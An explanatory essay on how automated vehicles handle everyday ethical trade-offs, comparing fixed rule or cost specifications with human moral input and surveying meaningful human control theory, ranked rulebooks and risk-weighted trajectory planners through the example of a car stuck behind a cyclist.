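# Fixed ethical specifications and human moral input in automated vehicles

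## What is the choice between fixed ethical rules and human input while driving?

In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the driving. Some of these vehicles have a human driver who supervises, while others carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In both kinds, the software has to make trade-offs between things people care about, such as safety and speed, or comfort and strict compliance with traffic law. Engineers and regulators can settle these trade-offs before the vehicle goes into service by giving it a fixed ethical specification, meaning rules, priorities or weights that do not change during a trip. Or they can keep the vehicle open to human moral judgement while it is on the road. A manufacturer can combine the two approaches, so the practical question is which decisions to settle in advance and which to leave open to human input.

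### The car behind the cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video of a commuter riding to an important meeting in an automated car. At its present speed, the car will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, but it comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines make it illegal to cross into the opposite lane, which is empty at the moment, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next, and why.

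The passenger wants to get to the meeting, and the cyclist wants to ride safely and in some comfort. A car that squeezes past the cyclist is dangerous, but one that follows closely for a long stretch is stressful. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) count both against the car when they model the cyclist's side of this scene in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*.

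The lawmaker is not on the road but also has a reason for the rule. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Double white lines* says that such lines usually separate opposing traffic where drivers have a limited view of the road. An empty lane is therefore weaker evidence that crossing is safe than it seems, because the line may be there to protect drivers who cannot see far enough to know that the lane will stay empty.

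No option satisfies everybody. If the car stays behind the cyclist, it obeys the law but makes the passenger late and eventually makes the cyclist uncomfortable. If it swings wide into the other lane to pass, the passenger and probably the cyclist are better off, but the car breaks a rule meant to prevent head-on collisions. If it passes without crossing the line, it obeys the lane marking but leaves the cyclist too little space.

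Some lawmakers have written exceptions into the rules. Under Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, reprinted in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, a driver may cross a solid line to overtake a cycle travelling at 10 mph or less, provided the road is clear. One of the 18 experts, a safety consultant in the UK, had this rule in mind and expected the car to overtake. But the exception doesn't cover a car doing 30 mph behind a cyclist doing 15 mph, so the conflict remains in that case. Better rules reduce the number of awkward cases, but they also create new ones just outside each exception.

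### How the software picks a path

An automated vehicle collects data about its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, often including lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Software uses the data to estimate where the road is, and where vehicles and people are now and will probably be in a few seconds. A planner then compares possible paths and chooses one. A controller converts that path into steering and acceleration, recalculating at every time step and slowing the car if a collision seems imminent.

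The ethics sits mostly in the planner, and specifically in what engineers call a cost. A cost is a number that stands for how bad a path is. The planner that Suryana and colleagues used in their simulation joins short, ready-made movements into longer paths, works out a cost for each path and searches for the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum:

cost of a path = w₁ × length + w₂ × lack of smoothness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × use of areas that traffic rules prohibit

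The weights (the w's) set how much extra distance or jerkiness the car will accept to keep farther from an obstacle or stay on the correct side of a line. A very large w₄ effectively stops the car from crossing the double line, because any path that crosses it scores worse than any path that doesn't. In the simulation, the car with this ordinary set-up never tried to overtake the cyclist and trailed behind all the way, slowing down and speeding up.

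The weight made the car treat the line as more important than the meeting, though nobody had to write that priority down. The sum also has no term for the passenger's lateness (length is distance, not time) or for the cyclist's unease with a car close behind. A fixed ethical specification can therefore look like plain engineering, and its makers may not have thought of it as ethics.

### Who is driving, and where

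How a person can influence the car's behaviour depends on how much of the driving the software does. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and two of its levels matter most here. At Level 2, or partial automation, the software steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. According to SAE International's *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021), the human must constantly supervise and steer, brake or accelerate as needed to stay safe. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the software does all the driving under limited conditions and nobody in the vehicle has to take over. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, work this way.

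Level 3 falls in between, since the driver may look away but has to take the wheel back when the system signals. It remains very rare, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that gave drivers 10 seconds' warning, but left it out of its latest model update in early 2026. By contrast, around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2, up from less than 1% ten years earlier.

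Each automated feature also has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

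A domain of this kind defines where the car may drive, but not what it should do about the cyclist. A slow bicycle on a clear day, on a road the company has already mapped, can fall well inside the domain. If the sensors are working, the software has no technical reason to stop or call for help, because the only difficulty is deciding what matters more.

Who can make the decision depends on the level of automation. Five of the 18 experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed described the human driver taking control and passing the cyclist, in some cases to avoid being late. One thought the car's programming would prevent it from overtaking and the driver would overrule it. Relying on the driver makes sense for partial automation, but not for a robotaxi, where the person in the back seat is a customer who may not have a driving licence.

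### When human judgement can enter

There are four points at which a person's moral judgement can affect what the car does behind the cyclist.

- Before deployment: lawmakers and engineers write rules, priorities and cost weights into the software.
- During a manoeuvre: a check inside the vehicle compares the current plan with a model of people's reasons, or a driver overrides the software.
- During a trip: a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle advice or permission while the software keeps driving, which is called remote assistance.
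- Between trips: the company, an owner or a public authority revises the vehicle's priorities, usually through a software update.

Some of these mechanisms are already standard. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) announced new terms for remote support, a sign that the industry needed a shared vocabulary for it. The IEA notes that robotaxi companies run their cars as central fleets, so they can monitor performance and update every car. Sidley explains that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and learn from them. None of this guarantees that anyone will revisit an ethical priority. For example, a car that drives slowly but legally behind cyclists all year, without a collision, may never produce a reportable event.

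The trade-off across the four points is mostly between time to deliberate and local knowledge. Before deployment, people with opposing interests can debate for months, but they don't know the particular road or cyclist the car will encounter. The commuter knows the road well, at least up to the next bend, but has a meeting to get to, and that pressure makes it harder to judge someone else's risk well. A remote assistant isn't under that pressure but sees only what the car's sensors transmit.

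Unlike the other parties, the cyclist has no way to give input during the overtaking itself, and can only write to a legislator before the car is built or complain to the company afterwards. During the overtaking, the cyclist's reasons count only if somebody put them into the software earlier or if the person in control happens to care about them. This matters for the philosophical idea of meaningful human control, which requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and that some human be answerable for it. Letting a human make the decision does not by itself bring in the reasons of everyone concerned.

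### Everyday trade-offs and crash dilemmas

Much of the debate about ethics in automated vehicles has focused on more dramatic cases. For example, a person suddenly appears in front of a car nearing a tunnel, and the car must either hit and kill that person or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Philosophers call these trolley cases, after an older thought experiment about a runaway tram. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* (2018), the ethicist Johannes Himmelreich called such extreme situations a distraction and argued that mundane ones raise the hard questions.

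One argument for this view is that the conditions in trolley cases may be incompatible in a real car. The crash must be unavoidable, yet the car must still be able to control whom it hits. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't. If everything works and the car is going slowly, the pedestrian might die while the passenger is only injured, so the harms are unequal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there may be no time to steer. Such crashes could still happen, but these problems suggest that the textbook version, with two equal harms, full control and certain outcomes, is a poor model of a planner's task, which involves a range of outcomes with different probabilities.

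The other part concerns how software changes ordinary driving. A person approaching a crosswalk with a blocked view slows down by feel, but a planner needs figures for how much to slow, how far ahead, and at what probability of someone stepping out. Every car with that software then uses the same figures at every crosswalk. One driver's slight impatience around cyclists makes little difference overall, but the same impatience across a fleet is a policy. Himmelreich concludes that a city or a society has to agree on how these cars should drive. Copying human drivers would not avoid the problem, because they yield more or less readily depending on the pedestrian's age and race, and few people would want to make that a policy.

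Robotaxi fleets are now big enough for this choice to matter in practice. The IEA puts the world's fleet at 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, after it more than doubled in 2025. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

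Defenders of trolley cases can fairly reply that rare cases still happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* relays Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, as some estimates suggest, even one trolley case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. Somebody has to decide what the car does in these cases, because a car without a rule for them still does something, and its behavior follows from penalties that engineers chose with other situations in mind.

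That seems right, and it means the everyday cases are far more common. If, for illustration, one in a hundred Waymo rides in California met a conflict like the one with the cyclist, there would be about 510 a day, and one company in one state would reach Schwartz's yearly world total in two days. The stakes in each are much lower, and a thousand deaths would outweigh a great many late arrivals. But everyday choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to approach a blocked crosswalk, also carry small risks to life that add up.

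A crash dilemma also differs from the cyclist case in timing, which may matter more than the numbers for the choice between fixed rules and human input. A crash dilemma is over in a second or two, too fast for a passenger to weigh it or a remote assistant to answer a call about it, so people have to decide how the car should respond before deployment or revise that decision between trips. The car may be behind the cyclist for several minutes, which is long enough to ask a passenger or remote assistant.

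## What does it mean for a car to respond to human reasons?

A person can have a say over a machine without controlling it. For example, they may be able to press a button but lack the time or information to know when to press it. The theory of meaningful human control tries to work out what else real control requires. It began in a debate about weapons, and philosophers and engineers, mostly at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, later applied it to cars.

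### From weapons to cars

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks about weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. Critics feared that such weapons couldn't tell civilians from fighters, and some thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. Critics also worried about what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a machine kills the wrong people and nobody can fairly be blamed.

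Many governments agreed that humans should keep meaningful control, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when a person is responsible for an action. On their account, a person has the control that responsibility requires only if the process that produces the action can recognise good reasons and act on them, and is also the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may lack this control because they can't run outside to help an injured stranger, even when they see every reason to. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but still lacks it, because the reasons are somebody else's.

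Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account from a single mind to a whole system of the machine, the people who design and use it, and the rules and surroundings they work in. The system has to meet both a tracking condition, adapted from responsiveness to reasons, and a tracing condition, adapted from ownership.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A system can get the right result without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It was checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a system meets the tracking condition therefore depends on what it would do if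 the facts, or people's reasons, were different.

The ordinary planner from the cyclist simulation partly passes this test. It kept the car behind the cyclist, as the lawmaker would want. If the authorities replaced the double line with a broken one, the penalty for crossing would disappear and the car could pass, so to that extent the car tracks the lawmaker's reasons. But the car would still stay behind the cyclist if the passenger were on the way to a hospital instead of a meeting, or if the cyclist waved the car past, because neither fact changes any term in the planner's cost function.

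A car has to track only some human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require an automated vehicle to obey all the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's own interpretation of them. They also count the surroundings as part of the system. If a vehicle can't deal safely with cyclists, the authorities may still be able to keep it under meaningful human control by giving the vehicle a separate lane.

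The standard example of failure is a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the driver had two reasons that came into conflict, wanting the car to steer and wanting to arrive safely. The car responded to the first, but it didn't detect the lorry. It also didn't detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so it didn't slow down and pull over when he failed to react to its warnings. The car would have obeyed him if he had braked in time, but it still failed to serve his wish to arrive safely, which was presumably the reason he cared about most.

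### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

This person need not be in control at the moment something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to drive well at the time of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink and then drive. A robotaxi could meet the condition in a similar way. Suppose the company's head of safety approves the rule for passing cyclists, knowing the sensors' range around a bend and that an injured cyclist would be right to demand an explanation. We can then trace the car's behaviour back to the head of safety.

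The condition fails if one party has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. For example, a manufacturer may understand the limits of its system but use the terms and conditions to make drivers responsible, while a driver accepts that responsibility but badly overestimates the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that something like this may have happened in the 2016 crash. The driver may have had too little training or experience with a partly automated car, and the name "Autopilot" probably encouraged him to overestimate it. If so, it is hard to hold him fully responsible, even if he had agreed to be.

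Tracing is also meant to prevent harm, because a person who understands the system and expects to answer for it has the knowledge and the motive to fix a problem before anyone gets hurt.

### Near and distant reasons

Tracking raises the question of whose reasons the vehicle should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio approach it by ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. Near reasons are simple and usually come just before the movement they explain. Distant reasons are more complex, concern the more distant future, and influence the vehicle through nearer reasons. For example, three reasons explain the same turn of the wheel when a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves it to get home, and wants to get home to be rested for work tomorrow.

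Applied to the car behind the cyclist, the scale looks roughly like this. The rows are only markers on a continuous line.

| Distance from the car's movement | Example | Who typically has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Steer left now | Driver |
| Near | Overtake this cyclist | Driver |
| Farther | Get to the meeting on time | Driver or passenger |
| Farthest | Keep oncoming traffic safe by obeying the double line | Lawmakers and society |

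The scale extends an older model from traffic psychology, in which John Michon divided driving into operating the controls, carrying out manoeuvres and planning the trip. Michon's model covers only the driver, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add norms and laws, so their scale also includes people who never operate the car. An engineer can identify which reasons change the vehicle's behaviour and who typically has them, and so work out who has some control over the vehicle.

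To show how a designer might use the scale, they propose a simple algorithm. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then responds to the nearest of those that remain. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the other story, John sees the same wreck and would rather not stop. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

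When the car is behind the cyclist, this algorithm would keep it in its lane, because the commuter's wish to swing out conflicts with the law, as does any plan to be on time that depends on crossing the line. A planner with a very heavy penalty for crossing reaches the same result. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist on the algorithm, and note that another policy could favour individual freedom by giving some near reasons priority. Their scale can be used to locate a reason, but not to decide which reason ought to prevail. It also has no obvious place for the cyclist, whose reasons can enter only through a norm that someone else has adopted, such as a minimum passing distance.

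Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the condition to the whole system, including its people. This is their reply to the further objection that a machine can't recognise reasons and the conflicts between them without understanding a good deal about human life. A car can respond to the reason behind a speed limit if the people who designed the road and the software understood that reason, even though the car doesn't.

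### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into engineering instructions, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four more practical properties in *Meaningful human control*. They developed the list through structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, so it is a considered proposal, not an experimental result.

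They begin by asking designers to extend the operational design domain with a moral domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use. For a car, the moral domain might include avoiding crashes, saving travel time and giving older people more independence, and the designers would have to say how the car should behave when these goals conflict. For the car behind the cyclist, a team using this property would at least have to ask whether crossing the line is inside the moral domain.

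The people and the software also need compatible models of the situation and of each other. If the driver thinks the car is in control while the software has assigned control to the driver, nobody is driving. The software also has to model other road users, and designers have to decide whether a pedestrian's position and path are enough or whether it also needs the person's age and likely intentions.

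The next rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have the final say over a highly automated car but have lost track of the road, or have lost the skill to drive well after months of letting the car drive. A last-second warning leaves the driver with authority but without the ability to use it. By this rule, it would be absurd to blame a robotaxi passenger for how the car behaves around a cyclist.

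Finally, every action of the software should have an explicit link to a human decision. A person who makes a morally important choice about the system should know that they are responsible for it. An investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to an outcome, so companies have to keep records of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

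### Does a human have to be involved during the trip?

A car can meet the definition of tracking without anyone watching it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. They write that a system can sometimes ignore its operator's reasons and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of other people, such as designers, programmers or legislators. So a robotaxi behind the cyclist could pass the test with no one involved at the time, if people had built in the right responses beforehand.

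The Delft researchers Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) held to this view in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, calling the theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory" and applying it even where no human operates the vehicle. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio even argue that more automation can mean more human control. A Tesla that had detected the lorry and braked by itself would have responded better to its driver's reasons than one that left the braking to him.

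Others read "control" more literally. In the weapons debate, some scholars held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others thought careful planning before deployment could be enough. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends some military systems that select and engage targets with no human input at the time. For AI in general, Liu and Xu want people to be able to understand and correct a system at the critical stages of its operation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues build on the Delft theory, but say the responsible humans should be able to influence the system throughout its operation. If that applies to the scene with the cyclist, a robotaxi with no passenger controls needs someone it can contact.

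In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) take the opposite position, which they call "human before the loop". They consider cars at Level 3 and above, which act without a supervising driver, and argue that people control these cars by taking part in the system's design, development and governance. Members of the public help decide which values count, regulators check the result against the law, and engineers write it into an ethical goal function, a mathematical statement of what society wants from the car's driving. Gros and colleagues object to cars that learn to drive purely from data, partly because such cars contain no explicit statement of values for people to inspect or correct.

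Gros and colleagues include a feedback loop in which the public and regulators keep revising the values as norms change, so the car's ethics aren't fixed for good. That would help if society came to care more about cyclists over the next ten years, but it wouldn't help a passenger who is on the way to hospital today unless somebody had already thought of that case and given the car a way to detect it.

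So the disagreement depends largely on how much people can foresee about what will matter on a trip. If the important differences between trips are few and detectable, built-in reasons can satisfy tracking, and a live human adds little except another opportunity for error. If many of those differences are surprises, a car with nobody to consult will keep acting on outdated reasons. We can't determine from the theory alone which is true of ordinary driving. The theory does imply that a human on call is valuable only as a means of making the car responsive to human reasons, which a remote assistant who approves every request without looking fails to do.

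### What people want and what they have reason to do

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) accepts the theory's basic approach but thinks its users have been tracking the wrong thing. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead a person to act, from normative reasons, which are the facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their scale in terms of intentions, plans and norms, which Veluwenkamp says are not, strictly speaking, reasons.

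The argument for tracking normative reasons goes back to Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain why, for example, a person compelled by an addiction lacks control. Such a person has plenty of motivating reasons and acts on them, but can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If people lack control because they can't respond to normative reasons, a theory built on this account should require a system to respond to normative reasons too.

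Human input can make a car do what a person asks without making it respond to their reasons. Suppose the commuter believes the opposite lane is clear and tells the car to overtake, but a van is coming around the bend. A car that pulls out is tracking the commuter's intention, while one that refuses is tracking the commuter's reasons, since the van is a strong reason not to overtake. A design that offers a button may therefore ensure only that the car obeys. A fixed specification has a similar problem, because it records what its designers believed to be good reasons, and they can also be wrong.

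Some philosophers tie a person's reasons to their motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of these philosophers mean the motivations someone would have under ideal conditions, so tracking actual motivations would still be a mistake. That seems right to me as a reading of the theory's foundations, but it makes the engineering harder, because a car can detect that somebody has pressed a button much more easily than it can establish what they have good reason to do.

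Veluwenkamp also disputes the suggestion, made by defenders of the theory, that we can find out who is responsible by asking whose reasons the system tracks. On some moral theories, reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that staying back would spare the cyclist distress is equally a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the lawmaker. If all reasons are like that, knowing which reasons the car tracks doesn't help us work out whom to hold responsible.

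Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders. They could reject moral theories of this kind, which would be hard to justify because many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to individuals, but they would then need a new foundation for the theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, which seems to require the smallest concession. The scale of reasons would still help designers see which considerations a car responds to, but it would no longer be used to identify the responsible person.

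### Is the theory too vague?

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list similar complaints, including that the concept gives designers no concrete guidance. Their four properties are one response to these complaints, and a scoring table that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe for the tracing condition is another. Assessors use a six-point scale to rate each person connected with the vehicle on operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of moral responsibility. They take the highest score anyone achieves in each category, and the lowest of these four scores is the final result.

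The table is more concrete, but taking the best score on each point hides whether any one person scores well on all of them. Suppose the engineers understand the car very well but feel no responsibility for it, while the driver feels fully responsible but barely understands it. The car would get high marks for both understanding and responsibility even though no single person has both, which is what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. To detect this, an assessor would have to score each person across all the points before comparing people.

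Researchers have made more progress on tracking than on tracing. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) used software to evaluate a car's planned paths against human reasons. Suryana found signs of tracking in simulator data but concluded that behaviour alone can't establish tracing.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the commuter, the cyclist, oncoming drivers, the manufacturer and the legislature all have a stake in the overtaking, and the definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit this. They answer that choosing the relevant people and reasons is mostly up to society, and that nobody should standardise the choice once and for all.

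That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher, since a formula that settled every conflict between road users would be hard to believe. But it makes the theory weaker than its name suggests. A company can say that its car is under meaningful human control because it tracks the lawmaker's reasons, a cycling group can deny it because the car ignores the cyclist's, and both can quote the definition correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control, so that someone can be held to account for it, and still pursue bad goals. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. A robotaxi company's cars might likewise be under meaningful human control if the company deliberately had them squeeze past cyclists to save time.

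Even if a society agreed on whose reasons count, those reasons might not settle what the car should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases create a problem for both tracking and tracing. The passenger's ten minutes and the cyclist's peace of mind may have no common measure, which would make passing and waiting equally defensible. A car that tracked all the reasons perfectly would still need someone to choose, either in advance for every such car or on the road for this one.

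## How are ethical objectives written into a car before it drives?

Poszler (2024) argues in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies need to program ethical decisions in advance, including everyday ones such as how much distance a self-driving car keeps from other road users. The four main ways to do this are ranking rules, adding up weighted risks, having the car optimise a goal function that a public body has approved, and training the car on recordings of driving, which leaves the trade-offs implicit.

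### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule is a function that takes a possible course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number for how badly the car would break the rule, with zero meaning full compliance.

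The size of a rule's violation score matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule returned only 0 or 1, driving at 46 km/h in a 45 km/h zone would score as badly as driving at 90. If the rule instead multiplies the time above the limit by the excess speed, the car breaks it as little as it can. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy that the impact transfers to human bodies, so that the car brakes even when it can't avoid the impact.

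The planner compares two paths by how badly each one breaks each rule. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly. If the rules form a single strict order, the planner compares paths on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. A gain in comfort therefore can't make up for a worse breach of a higher-ranked safety rule.

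Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as two rules that designers might leave unranked. Designers can also give rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. An ordinary weighted planner is therefore a rulebook in which every rule has the same rank, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains.

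In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, so it must either hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line. It crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher. If another vehicle is coming the other way, both paths end in a collision. The team tested a case like this by making two virtual vehicles appear to the planner 12 metres ahead of a car doing about 34 km/h. When they treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When they gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking results in a harder impact but less blame, and the people in either vehicle might not agree to that.

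They also tried two rankings for passing a parked vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, and when the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed with less room. Both rankings put getting past the blockage first, so neither would make a car wait. Behind the cyclist, the car has to give up room for the cyclist, its place in the lane, or progress, and under a strict ranking it gives up whichever ranks lowest.

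In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They thought human safety clearly belonged at the top and the order of everything else was open to debate. In their view, the priorities that concern safety and liability should come from regulation after a public discussion, not from engineers.

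In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules, ranked them in groups, and tested how well the ranking matched people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios. The ranking matched these preferences about 81% of the time. That's close to the most anyone could expect, since a typical participant agreed with the overall human preference only about 84% of the time.

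Agreement rose to 85–86% when they reordered the groups separately for each scenario. The gain isn't very impressive in itself, because tuning a ranking to people's answers can hardly make it agree with them less. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the standard ranking favoured swerving to keep a distance from them. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians were the ones who had come too close. The standard ranking worked well on average but gave the wrong answer here because none of its rules covered who had caused the problem.

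Strict ranking is also slow to compute, since the software has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each level of priority. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, avoided this in a research prototype at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They put safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency in four tiers and made the penalties for each tier far larger than those for the tier below. The prototype makes a new plan ten times a second and logs how far each plan departs from each rule. A ranking that has to run in real time may therefore turn out to be a set of very unequal weights, and they acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one.

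### Weighted risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk each possible path would impose on every person nearby. At each time step, the software generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability of a collision, p, and the harm a collision would cause, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is p × H. The harm estimate comes from a statistical model based on American crash records, and depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is protected by a vehicle.

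The software then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. For the paths that remain, it adds the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time, and picks the cheapest. The risk cost is:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

Average risk is the utilitarian part, and minimising it alone would give the best result for road users as a whole. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Worst harm, which reflects the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The responsibility term gives less weight to risks to people who create danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The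 discount never reaches 100%, so everyone's risk still counts.

These terms can conflict. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives each a risk of 4. The first has a lower average risk, 3 against 4, but the second has no inequality. If inequality is the difference between the two risks, and the car weights it equally with average risk and counts nothing else, the first path scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the second scores 4. The car picks the lower score, which adds 3 to the passenger's risk to take 1 off the cyclist's. Some people would call that fair, since the passenger benefits from the trip and the cyclist doesn't. Others would call it a waste of safety, and a formula can't settle who is right.

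Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios alongside a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower. The simulation produced too few crashes to support as strong a conclusion about actual harm, and the harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

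They used equal weights only as an example, and think the real weights should come from agreement among road users. The same goes for the maximum acceptable risk, which they illustrate with a car that stays behind some cyclists because overtaking would exceed the limit. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk, which adds another choice for someone to make in advance.

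### What the planner may not weigh

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a case in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the car could either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. A risk formula could in principle consider who the people are, for instance by giving a child's life more weight than an old person's. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age, gender and quality of life out of theirs, partly to comply with the law and the recommendations of ethics committees.

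In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. Parliament put a version of this rule into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the Act, if a driverless vehicle can't avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh the two lives by personal characteristics. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, though it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

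Under the ban, a planner can apparently still treat a cyclist differently from a lorry driver, because the cyclist's lack of a metal shell is a fact about the situation, not the person. The ban also doesn't settle how much risk is justified to avoid a given delay, which is the question in the cyclist case.

### One number in an office

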